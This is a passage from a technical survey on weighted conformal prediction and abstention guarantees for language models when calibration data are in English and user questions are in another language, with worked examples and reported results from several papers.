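Nobody knows the true ratio for real questions, but a classifier can estimate it from the questions alone. The deployer trains the classifier to tell calibration questions from target questions. If the two training samples are equal in size and the classifier gives a question a probability p of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). If the sizes differ, the deployer multiplies p/(1 − p) by the number of calibration questions divided by the number of target questions.

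A classifier probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4, 0.99 gives 99, and 0.999 gives 999. Near 1, a change of less than one percentage point in the classifier's output can therefore multiply a weight by about ten. Few classifiers produce probabilities that accurate near 0 or 1.

The guarantee is no longer exact when the weights are estimated. Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès under which the loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. If the deployer estimates 0.4 for short questions and 2.8 for long ones, instead of 0.2 and 3.4, the bound allows a loss of 15 percentage points. The actual loss is likely to be much smaller. For example, if the resulting threshold misses 3% of short questions and 13% of long ones, the true miss rate is 11.5% instead of 10%. Pournaderi proves that an error in the weights reduces coverage only to the extent that it is related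 to the scores, which a deployer cannot check without labels in the target language.

### When most of the mass is at infinity

A large ratio for the new question causes a different problem. With 100 calibration examples of weight 1 and a new question of weight 50, the mass at infinity is 50/150, or one third. The calibration scores hold the other two thirds, so no finite threshold reaches 90%. The threshold is therefore infinite, every option enters the prediction set, and the system abstains under the one-option rule. If all the traffic is like this, the system always abstains.

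The same thing happens in the more realistic case where the target questions resemble only one English question in fifty, so two of the 100 calibration examples have weight 50 and the rest have weight zero. At a 10% error level, the threshold is finite only if the new question's weight is at most one ninth of the total calibration weight, or about 11 in this example.

### Why language is a hard case

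The theory's two assumptions seem to conflict when the calibration data are in English and the questions are in Swahili, although the theory does not mention languages. The argument below is an inference from the theory, not a published result.

On raw text, the two languages barely overlap, even though they share an alphabet. Suppose a classifier gives each English question a 0.1% chance of being Swahili and each Swahili question a 99.9% chance. Each English example then has a weight of about 0.001, so 1,000 of them have a total weight of about 1. A new Swahili question has a weight of 999, which puts 99.9% of the mass at infinity, so the system abstains on everything.

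Comparing meanings instead of words can even out the weights, but it does not correct the English threshold for another language. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a multilingual one can place a Swahili question very close to its English translation. The classifier then can barely tell the two languages apart, and if the subjects are the same, all the weights are close to 1, which gives the ordinary English threshold. That threshold would be correct if the model's scores depended only on what the question means, but they also depend on how well the model processes the language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports that across 25 models, accuracy fell in all 13 non-English languages tested while confidence fell only about half as far. The distribution of scores therefore changes with the language even for questions with the same embedding, and reweighting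 English scores cannot measure that change.

An embedding that keeps some information about the language lies between these extremes. It might give extra weight to English questions about Nairobi or maize farming, which could well match the subjects of Swahili traffic. But the model's scores on those questions still come from English input. Weighting hard English questions heavily enough might happen to reproduce the Swahili scores, but the unlabelled data could not confirm it.

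Weighting by the model's own confidence has a similar limit. It would select English questions on which the model is as unsure as it is on Swahili ones. This would work if equal confidence meant equal accuracy in both languages. If confidence falls only half as far as accuracy from English to Swahili, the weighting would not restore all of the lost coverage.

Reweighting is much easier to justify when the calibration data and the traffic are in the same language. A team with labelled Swahili exam questions could reweight them to match the mix of subjects in its Swahili traffic, provided the exam includes questions on all of those subjects. However, this requires Swahili labels, which reweighting English data was supposed to make unnecessary.

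### Weighting by similarity

Researchers who apply these ideas to language models mostly work in an embedding space. An early example, *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024), weights calibration data by distance alone to build prediction sets for the next token (a word or piece of a word) in machine translation. At each step, the method finds the 100 stored cases whose internal model states are nearest to the current one, gives closer cases more weight, and computes a threshold from their scores.

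Coverage was measured by feeding the model a reference translation and checking whether each next token was in the prediction set. For German to English, with the smaller of two translation models and ordinary squared distance, coverage was 83% and the average set held 17% of the vocabulary. With the larger model, the figures were 89% and 25%. An earlier conformal method covered more than 99% in both cases, but only by including at least 94% of the vocabulary. Results for Japanese to English were similar.

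The experiment by Ulmer and colleagues involves several languages, but it does not test whether calibration in one language works for another, which is the question when the input language changes. They tested a shift by corrupting the model's internal representations. Their weights also depend on the data, and they acknowledge that the original proof assumes fixed weights.

Lin and colleagues replace distance with an estimated density ratio. Their method, Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction (DS-CP), needs labelled questions from a source domain and a batch of unlabelled questions from the target domain:

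1. Convert both sets of questions into embeddings.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and turn its probabilities into a weight wᵢ for each labelled question.
3. Choose a single weight λ to use at infinity in place of the new question's own weight. The default is the largest calibration weight.
4. Take the weighted 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores, with mass λ / (Σwᵢ + λ) at infinity. This one threshold serves the whole batch.

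Replacing the new question's weight prevents the collapse described above. With 100 calibration examples of weight 1 and a new question of weight 50, λ is 1, and the mass at infinity falls from 33% to 1%. The threshold is now finite, so the system can answer again, but it is the same as the ordinary unweighted threshold, the 91st of 100 scores. DS-CP has therefore discarded the evidence, given by the weight of 50, that the calibration data contained little like this question.

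With the default λ, only uneven calibration weights make DS-CP more cautious. Lin and colleagues write that uniformly low weights, a sign of a large shift, also have this effect, but with this λ, multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. If 1,000 English questions each have a weight of 0.001 relative to Swahili, λ is also 0.001, and the threshold is the same as for English.

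#### What DS-CP guarantees

Lin and colleagues prove that, as long as λ is at least the largest calibration weight,

set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ E[πᵢ · dᵢ],

where πᵢ is the mass on calibration example i and dᵢ is the total variation distance from the bound of Barber and colleagues, here computed with the weights held fixed. The advance on that bound is that the weights may come from the data.

The distances still depend on the missing labels. To bound them, Lin and colleagues assume that a score's distribution depends only on the question's embedding, by the same rule in source and target, and that two questions whose embeddings are a distance D apart have score distributions that differ by at most L × D. If the scores are also conditionally independent given the embeddings, the loss of coverage is at most 2L times the weighted average embedding distance between the calibration questions and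 the new one.

The smoothness assumption is plausible for two school subjects in English. But a Swahili question and its English translation could be almost zero distance apart in a multilingual embedding and still have quite different scores. The smoothness bound would then imply almost no loss of coverage, but its assumption would be false. The bound in terms of dᵢ would still hold, but the distances in it would be large and nobody can measure them.

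The method's caution depends on the effective sample size, n_eff. With the default λ, the mass at infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). A finite threshold at a 10% error level requires this mass to be at most 10%, so at least 9 effective examples are necessary and 81 are always enough. Between 9 and 81, whether the threshold is finite depends on the largest weight. With one example of weight 1 and 790 of weight 0.01, n_eff is about 73, but the mass at infinity is 10.1%, so every set contains every option.

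A finite threshold may also be too high to be useful. With nine equally weighted examples, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, which can easily admit most of the options.

#### The test on exam subjects

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a version of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, that has 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects, using 16 open models from families such as Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen. The target coverage was 90%.

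Ordinary conformal prediction fell well below the target on some pairs for every model, and for several models it missed the target on more than half the pairs. DS-CP raised the median coverage for every model and reduced but did not eliminate the number of bad cases. The gains were largest where the ordinary method failed most, and the prediction sets grew modestly. Three embedding models and three kinds of classifier gave similar results.

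The gain in coverage may not come entirely from giving more weight to relevant questions. A larger shift tends to make the weights more uneven, which increases the mass at infinity and enlarges the sets, even if the heavily weighted questions are no more relevant than the others. When Lin and colleagues reduced λ below the largest weight, coverage could again fall short on pairs with large shifts, so some of the gain seems to come from the larger sets. Randomly shuffling the weights among the calibration questions would separate the two effects.

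This result is only partly encouraging for changes of language. DS-CP handled much of the change in subject and model accuracy that comes with, for example, moving from history to chemistry. But all 272 shifts were between subjects, so the experiment did not test questions that keep their meaning in another language but that the model processes less accurately.

### Limiting the weights and dropping questions

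Kernel mean matching (KMM) chooses the weights directly, without a classifier, so it does not divide by tiny probabilities. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) chooses weights that make the weighted calibration inputs match the target inputs as closely as possible on a large family of smooth functions. It caps each weight at a fixed limit, 30 in the experiments, and keeps the average weight near 1.

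Their bound on the coverage error is the sum of two terms, one for the remaining mismatch between the inputs and one for the effective sample size. At 95% confidence, the second term is about 6.2/√n_eff. With the 342 effective examples of the short-and-long case, that term alone is 34 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points would take almost 3,900 effective examples. The bound explains why evenly distributed weights help, but it is too loose to certify a system with a calibration set of ordinary size.

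A selective version also decides which target questions to keep. It gives each a selection weight between 0 and 1, drops those the calibration data cannot match, and computes the threshold for the rest. Dropping a question is another form of abstention, based on missing calibration data rather than low confidence. The coverage guarantee applies only to the questions that remain. In the experiments, the method kept half of the test cases, so the answer rate under the one-option rule could not have exceeded 50%.

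In their tests, Laghuvarapu and colleagues predicted five chemical and biological properties of molecules, held out the 15% least like the rest, and measured how far coverage deviated from targets between 50% and 90%. The table gives the average absolute deviation in percentage points.

| Property | No weights | Classifier weights | KMM | Selective KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
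| Passage into the brain | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Inhibition of HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Effect on a heart ion channel | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Classifier weights made the HIV results considerably worse than using no weights. KMM improved on the unweighted threshold every time. The selective version did best, but it had the advantage of leaving out the half of the cases that were hardest to match. Even so, its coverage for passage into the brain was off by 21 points on average, and a user without labels could not have detected this.

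Selective KMM would tend to keep the Swahili questions most similar to the English calibration data. On raw text, these might be questions with many English loanwords. Because the method must keep a required share of the questions, it would keep some even if none overlapped with English. In a language-neutral embedding, it would probably drop few, since every question would appear to have a match in the English data.

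### The cost in English examples

Like the ordinary guarantee, the weighted one holds on average over possible calibration sets. Pournaderi asks how many calibration examples a weighted threshold needs to reach its target with high probability on the one set the deployer has.

Earlier guarantees divided the number of examples by the largest density ratio. Pournaderi shows that one can instead divide by the average ratio among the fraction α of target inputs with the highest ratios, where α is the error level. This average is often smaller than the maximum. In one of the paper's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the target population, giving its members a ratio of about 21. Dividing by the maximum would reduce 1,000 examples to 48. At a 5% error level, the subgroup accounts for only a fifth of the target inputs being averaged, so the average is 5.2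 and 1,000 examples count as about 192.

No method of setting the threshold can avoid this penalty entirely. Pournaderi proves that, for some distributions of scores, any threshold rule misses its target by an amount that grows with the mean squared density ratio. In the short-and-long example this mean is 2.92, and dividing 1,000 by 2.92 gives the same 342 effective examples as before.

The formula also gives a usable safety margin when the mix of questions changes moderately. To be 95% confident of 90% coverage with 1,000 English examples and the correct weights, the deployer should aim for about 94.5%, compared with about 92.4% without a shift. This increase is manageable, particularly because English labels are plentiful.

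A change of language could require far more data. If Swahili questions resembled only one English question in a hundred, with a density ratio of 100 for those and zero for the others, 1,000 English examples would have an effective sample size of 10. A deployer would need 100,000 English examples for an effective sample size of 1,000, and would still have to assume that the model does equally well on matching questions in both languages, which more English data cannot ensure.

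### Could translation pairs carry the labels across?

Reweighting leaves every calibration question in English. An alternative is to translate the questions into the target language and keep their answers. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) studies this kind of transfer for images and sensors. In its setting, a team has labelled examples from an old sensor and wants prediction sets for a new one. The team also has unlabelled pairs of recordings in which both sensors captured the same scene.

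The method learns from the pairs how to turn an old recording into a new one. It converts the labelled examples, runs the new model on the converted versions, and sets the threshold from the resulting scores. These scores therefore reflect how well the model handles the new kind of input, which reweighted English scores do not.

The conversion is never perfect, so Doula adds a correction that needs no labels. It compares the cumulative distributions of the model's uncertainty on converted and real inputs, and finds the largest gap in the direction that would indicate harder real inputs. It then adds an allowance for sampling error and subtracts the total from the permitted error level. An alternative correction reweights the converted examples to look more like real ones.

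The correction assumes that any worsening of the scores shows up, at least approximately, in the model's uncertainty. Doula proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without target labels, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible relation between inputs and answers must, in the worst case, return sets that contain 90% of the options on average.

On corrupted photographs, the conversion worked well by itself. On a benchmark with 100 classes and a 90% coverage target, it achieved 89% coverage with an average of 37 classes per set, almost the same as calibration with real target labels. Weighting the original examples without conversion gave 92% coverage but averaged 44 classes per set. In 11 of 328 configurations, coverage with the converted examples was more than one percentage point below the target. The uncertainty correction restored coverage in all 11 but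 made the sets 1.8 times as large.

Radar images converted to optical satellite images were harder. The measured gap was 32 points, more than the 10% error allowed. Coverage after correction was 99.9%, but the theorem could guarantee at most 68%.

For language, a machine translator could do the converting. Parallel texts, the usual training material for translators, would serve as the unlabelled pairs. A deployer would translate labelled English questions into Swahili, keep the answer key, and run the model on the Swahili versions. This avoids the conflict between overlap and accuracy because the calibration scores come from Swahili text.

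Reweighting also requires the correct answer to stay the same after translation. That is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, but much less so for questions about law, idiom or local institutions, where even a good translation can have a different answer. If the translation is bad, the question may have no correct option.

Translated questions may also be easier for the model than the ones Swahili speakers write. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* warns that test sets translated by language models understate the loss of accuracy. A threshold set on easier questions would exclude too many options, so coverage on real questions would fall below the target.

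Doula's correction is meant to catch this problem, but it can do so only if the model becomes less certain on the real questions. On the corrupted photographs, the part of the change in scores that was not reflected in the model's uncertainty was usually below one percentage point and never above 4.4. The correction might work less well for language models. If their confidence again fell only half as far as their accuracy, this time between translated and real Swahili, the correction would miss much of the problem.

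The sampling allowance is a further obstacle for small languages. With 1,000 converted and 1,000 real questions at 95% confidence, the allowance is 9.4 points even if the measured gap is zero. This leaves about 0.6 points of a 10% error budget, which makes the prediction sets very large. With 10,000 questions of each kind, the allowance is 3 points. Questions need no labels, so collecting 10,000 may be feasible for Swahili, but that is a lot for a language with little traffic.

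Translation pairs are thus a more promising way to use English labels than weights alone. But Doula's tests used images and sensor data, and the approach is untested on text in a low-resource language.

### The missing experiment

A limited search of preprints in December 2026 found no test of weighted conformal prediction that used calibration data from a high-resource language and test data from a low-resource one. The closest experiments do not weight the calibration data. *XDecideBench* (2026) and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) apply thresholds set in English unchanged to other languages, and *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compares pooled thresholds with per-language ones.

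Their test sets would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. One could calibrate on English, estimate weights from unlabelled Swahili questions in a multilingual embedding, and use the Swahili answers only to measure coverage. The weighted threshold should be compared with the unweighted English threshold, a threshold using the same weights in shuffled order, and one set on Swahili labels. On parallel items in a language-neutral embedding, the weights should be close to 1 and the weighted threshold should do no better than the English one. If it did better than the English one with the true weights but not with the shuffled ones, then some English questions would predict the model's behaviour in Swahili better than the theory gives reason to expect.

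## Theory and tests: abstention guarantees for free-text answers

Open questions lack the fixed list of options and the answer key that a conformal method can use on a multiple-choice exam. A model can phrase a correct answer in many ways and spreads its probability over all of them, so the probability of one wording is a poor guide to the answer's total probability, particularly when the answer is long. Even if the calibration data include a reference answer, a person or a program still has to judge whether the model's answer means the same thing. A free-text guarantee therefore needs a confidence measure that works on sentences and a reliable way to judge correctness. Both may work less well in a language with little available text.

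### Sampling answers and counting agreement

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, measure confidence by asking the model the same question several times. The version they tested works as follows:

1. Ask the question with the model's randomness turned off. This is the answer the user may see.
2. Ask ten more times with the randomness turned on.
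3. Count how many of the ten answers agree with the first. The model makes the comparison itself, with the question in view, because agreement depends on the question: "London" and "Paris" are equally good replies to a request for a European capital.
4. Show the answer if the count is at least λ, and abstain otherwise.

A variant that uses less compute gives the model all ten answers at once and has it estimate how many match. Averaging the possible counts, weighted by the model's probability for each, gives an expected count, which can take any value between 0 and 10.

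The threshold λ comes from conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error, provided that a stricter threshold can never increase the error. Let L(λ) be the share of the n calibration questions that receive a wrong answer at threshold λ, where an abstention does not count as wrong. The method picks the smallest λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

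If the questions are exchangeable, the probability that a new question receives a wrong answer is then at most α, on average over calibration sets. Multiplying both sides by n + 1 gives a simpler rule: the number of wrong answers, plus one, may not exceed α(n + 1). With 99 calibration questions and a 10% limit, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. Here is an invented case:

| Agreement required (λ) | Questions answered | Wrong answers |
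|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 31 |
| 5 | 81 | 18 |
| 7 | 68 | 12 |
| 8 | 60 | 9 |
| 9 | 47 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 |

The method sets λ = 8. The rule adds one error to cover the worst case, in which the new question also gets a wrong answer. That makes at most ten errors among 100 questions, each equally likely to be the new one.

This is a bound on error over all traffic, not on selective error, which is 15% in the example.

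The tests used Google's Gemini Pro on two English datasets. TriviaQA has factual questions with short answers. Temporal Sequences has puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, and the model often answers these at length. The table shows results with the largest calibration sets, 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. The last column is the reported error across all questions, divided by the answer rate.

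| Dataset and limit | Confidence measure | Answer rate | Error over all traffic | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Count of matches | 59.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected count | 66.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability of the answer | 38.6% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Count of matches | 0% | 0% | none answered |
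| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected count | 34.7% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability of the answer | 45.6% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

Every error rate was within its limit. Agreement was a much better measure on the long answers, but on TriviaQA it failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. With the plain count, the system never answered, apparently because Gemini repeated the same wrong answer so often that answering only at full agreement would still have produced errors on more than 10% of the questions. With the expected count, relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% raised the answer rate from 35% to 89% and lowered selective error from about 20% to 16%. The answers with the strongest agreement were therefore wrong more often than the rest, though with only 200 test questions this could be chance. The system clearly met the stricter limit by answering fewer questions, since the answers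 it gave were no more accurate.

The rule needs few labels. Even with no wrong answers among n labelled questions, 1/(n + 1) must not exceed the error limit α. A 5% limit therefore takes at least 19 labelled questions, and with 10 or 15 the tested system always abstained. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried versions that hold with 95% probability for the particular calibration set used. The most cautious of these answered no questions with 300 labels. Another reportedly answered more than 99% of the puzzles after calibration on ten labels at a 10% limit, although by its own formula ten labels can't guarantee an error rate below about 34%. Its small-sample results therefore don't show how much a system must abstain to meet that guarantee.

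### Guarantees on the answers users see

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue against bounding the error rate over all queries instead of the rate among answered queries (selective error), because anyone can see whether the system answered.

Two methods from 2026 bound selective error directly. Wang, Duan and colleagues call it the false discovery rate in *COIN*. Dong and Shinnou use nearly the same procedure in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, then compute an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. They choose the loosest threshold whose limit is below the target α. As in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selective error is then at most α with probability 1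 − δ.

The Clopper–Pearson bound gives the exact limit. Certifying a selective error of at most 10% with 95% confidence at one threshold takes 29 accepted answers if all are correct, or 46 if one is wrong. If the system accepts a fifth of the questions, getting 29 accepted answers takes about 145 labelled questions.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, an English multiple-choice dataset, splitting the data into calibration and test sets 100 times. They sampled ten answers per question and measured how much the meanings varied. On TriviaQA, with a 10% error target, average selective error stayed below 10% for every model, and answer rates ran from 52% for Qwen2.5-3B to almost 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. With a 5% target, answer rates ran from 24% to 72%, but Qwen2.5-3B had no certifiable threshold in 34 of the 100 splits and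 Vicuna-7B had none in 99. With Hoeffding's confidence limit, which is looser, six of the seven models had no certifiable threshold at 5%.

The guarantee counts a calibration set that yields no threshold as a success. This matters for weak models, since the few calibration sets that do yield a threshold tend to be those on which the model does better than usual by chance. Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA got a threshold for a 5% error target in only 14 splits, and its average test error in those splits was 5.5%.

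Testing many thresholds also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, but their experiments skip the division. Dong and Shinnou justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure, yet their published algorithm continues past failures. The rule in *COIN* accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. It can't start from the strictest threshold, however, because a threshold that accepts a single correct answer has an upper limit of 95% on its error rate. A deployer can avoid these difficulties by fixing a short list of thresholds in advance. Dividing δ = 5% among ten thresholds raises the minimum from 29 correct answers to 51.

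Wang and colleagues tested five language models on the same two datasets. With Qwen2.5-14B, average selective error stayed below the target even when they used only a tenth of the data for calibration. At a 15% target on CommonsenseQA, their method kept 85% of that model's correct answers, while an earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%.

### Fixing the answer rate, or learning the risk level

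Xu and colleagues first choose an answer rate, the share of questions the model should answer. They then rank the calibration questions by the model's uncertainty and set the threshold so that this share passes. This part of the guarantee needs no correctness labels, so it would be available in any language with a supply of typical questions. For example, a deployer could promise to answer 60% of Swahili questions without knowing how many of the answers are right.

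The lower bound on the share of released answers that are correct comes from Bayes' rule. It equals the share of correct answers that pass the threshold, times the model's accuracy, divided by the answer rate. If the model is right on half the questions, 75% of its correct answers pass and the system answers half the time, then about 75% of the released answers are correct. The derivation treats the accuracy observed on the calibration set as the true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions and accuracy near 50%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of five percentage points, so the result is better read as an estimate than as a guarantee.

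They also propose a better uncertainty score. It measures how much the model's internal representation of the question changes in the layers thought to store factual knowledge, and a trained classifier combines these measurements with the model's own confidence. On TruthfulQA, with the small model Gemma-3-4B, the score reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. On CommonsenseQA, the gain was only from 0.71 to 0.72. Across six English datasets, an average of 75.0% of released answers were correct. The score also uses many labels. Half of each dataset served as reference data and 30% as training data, leaving 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

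Instead of fixing one risk level for all questions, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CAP*, use reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks the conformal risk level for each input, and so gives one answer, a set of answers or none. They report that set coverage stayed at its 90% target while the AUROC for detecting false statements rose by up to 22.2%. Their theorem shows that the trained policy's overall coverage on held-out data reliably estimates its later coverage. If the policy was trained on English questions, its coverage would still have to be measured on labelled data in each new language.

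### Answers the model never samples

Some methods return a set of sampled answers instead of a single one. No threshold can make such a set contain a correct answer that the model never produced. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls a question matchable if its reference answer matches one of the sampled answers. Set coverage can't exceed the share of matchable questions.

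Azizi drew 50 answers per question, ten for each of five rewordings, and grouped them by meaning to build answer sets that would contain the reference answer for 90% of questions. The tests covered three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on six English datasets. In 16 of the 18 pairings of model and dataset, the target could not be met because the model produced the reference answer for fewer than 90% of questions. Qwen3-8B produced it for 81% of TriviaQA questions, 53% of PopQA questions and 37% of SimpleQA questions. Set coverage equalled these figures exactly, because the sets already included every sampled answer that could raise it. A larger model made little difference, as the share across all six datasets rose only from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B.

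Changing the input language can lower the ceiling, just as a harder dataset can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer appears among the samples for 95 of 100 English questions but only 60 of 100 in a weaker language. The last two rows assume the best case: the system shows the correct answer whenever it has sampled one, and it ranks all correct answers above the wrong ones.

| | English | Weaker language |
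|---|---|---|
| Correct answer among the samples | 95 | 60 |
| Highest possible set coverage | 95% | 60% |
| Most questions answered with selective error at most 10% | 100 | 66 |
| Most questions answered with error over all traffic at most 10% | 100 | 70 |

With 100 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is finite in English. In the weaker language, 40 questions have no correct sampled answer to score, so the threshold becomes infinite. The set then includes every sampled answer, but coverage is only 60%.

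A system that gives one answer or abstains can keep its guarantee in both languages by abstaining on the 40 questions, but it has to recognise them. If the model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled on 15 of these questions, an agreement threshold chosen for English accepts all 15 answers, and error over all traffic is at least 15%. Labelled questions in the weaker language would reveal this and force a stricter threshold, so the system would answer fewer questions.

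Azizi offers a guarantee only for matchable questions. Calibrating on these alone gives 90% coverage among them, or 54% of all questions in the weaker language. But the user can't tell which questions are matchable. A classifier can predict this from the wording, and if a share ρ of the questions it selects are unmatchable, coverage among those selected lies between 90% − ρ and 100% − ρ. In the tests, coverage averaged 74% on the selected questions and 65% overall.

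Azizi also tried abstaining when the samples suggested that the correct answer was missing, and counted an abstention as a success if the answer really was missing. The system succeeded on 92% of questions by that measure. It abstained on 46% of them, and the answer was missing in only 57% of those cases. Asking the question in English might bring the missing answer into the sample, although multilingual prompting carries no guarantee of its own.

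### Errors in the calibration labels

All these guarantees concern errors as the judge counts them, and the choice of judge matters even in English. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand on each dataset. Counting shared words made no mistakes on TriviaQA, but on the longer answers of Temporal Sequences, one word-overlap measure made 45 mistakes and another made 13. Gemini itself made 4 when asked to rate the similarity of answer and reference on a ten-point scale, with a cut-off of 7.

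A comparison of two other papers suggests how much the similarity cut-off for a correct answer can affect measured error. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6, while Wang and colleagues require 0.7. Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 8.8% over all questions in the first study. In the second, 19% of its accepted answers were wrong at a 23% target. On CommonsenseQA, where each answer is a letter, the two studies report similar figures, 16.8% and 16.5%. Different decoding settings and question samples may explain part of the TriviaQA gap. Both papers report that their guarantee held, but each tested it against its own correctness labels.

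A judge that wrongly rejects correct answers can make the system answer fewer questions than it could, while one that accepts wrong answers can break the guarantee. If the judge rejects one correct answer in ten, perhaps over a spelling variant or an inflected form, even a flawless system appears to be wrong 10% of the time, and the procedure can't certify a 10% target. If it accepts 30% of wrong answers, a measured selective error of 10% means the true error is about 14%. In the judging procedure of Xu and colleagues, a program compares each answer with the reference, and two stronger models re-examine only the answers it rejects, so the procedure guards against wrongful rejection but not wrongful acceptance.

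A deployer can check a sample of answers by hand to allow for the judge's wrongful acceptances. After finding 4 mistakes in 100 checks, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues add five percentage points to the measured error rate, so a 10% limit on measured error becomes a 15% limit on true error. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) sketches a way to set the judge's cut-off and the abstention threshold together from one calibration set. Both methods need hand-checked answers in the language of use, because a judge that errs on 4% of English answers may err far more often in Amharic.

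The measure of agreement matters less if the threshold comes from reliable labels in the same language. If the model can't tell two Amharic answers apart, it will count them as agreeing, and calibration on Amharic labels will produce a stricter threshold and more abstentions. A threshold set on English labels would not correct for this error. Using one model to measure agreement and judge correctness is riskier, because the same misunderstanding can make a wrong answer look confident in use and correct in the calibration data.

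For a calibration set of a few hundred questions, the safest judge is a fluent speaker who knows the subject and reads every answer. This removes the need for an automatic judge and for written reference answers. But the labels apply only to one model's answers, so the speaker has to read a new set whenever the operator installs a new model, whereas a multiple-choice key would remain valid.

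## Measurement studies: confidence and accuracy across languages

A confidence threshold set on English data can work in another language only if a given confidence corresponds to roughly the same accuracy in both. Researchers have measured this since 2022, mostly on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Most studies emphasise ECE, although AUROC matters more for abstention when labels are available to set the threshold.

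### Early results

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) studied mBERT and XLM-R, two models trained on text in about 100 languages. They fine-tuned both on English examples of four classification tasks, then tested them in other languages. On XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R had an expected calibration error of 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. But on a commonsense task, mBERT's error was roughly 23% both in English and in the other languages. XLM-R's calibration error was generally larger in languages with less training text or with grammar unlike that of English.

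Simple methods removed much of this error. Temperature scaling fitted only on English data halved XLM-R's average ECE on XNLI to 6.7%, and adding label smoothing during training lowered it to 4.9%. Using some labels in each language lowered it to 4.1%. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering in 2024, and calibration examples in several languages partly reduced the errors.

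Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied chat models in *MLINGCONF*. They used GPT-4 to translate four English question sets into four languages and discarded questions whose versions differed in meaning. They measured confidence from token probabilities, from the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true, and from a confidence score the model generated as text. The table averages over all three measures and all four question sets.

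| | English | Chinese | Japanese | French | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 23.0% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 29.8% | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | 22.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Calibration was usually worse outside English, but confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones nearly as well. This is fairly encouraging for anyone with enough labels to set a threshold in each language. However, the translation check removed 38% of the trivia questions, so the trivia results describe questions that translate easily. On questions about a particular country's culture or geography, the models were most accurate, and their confidence most reliable, in that country's language rather than in English.

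### Eight model families and over 100 languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used two sets of four-option questions translated by people: MMMLU, which has exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele, which has reading-comprehension questions in 122 language variants. Each prompt included eight worked examples in the language of the test. The MMMLU results were:

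| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya Expanse | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
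| Olmo 3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

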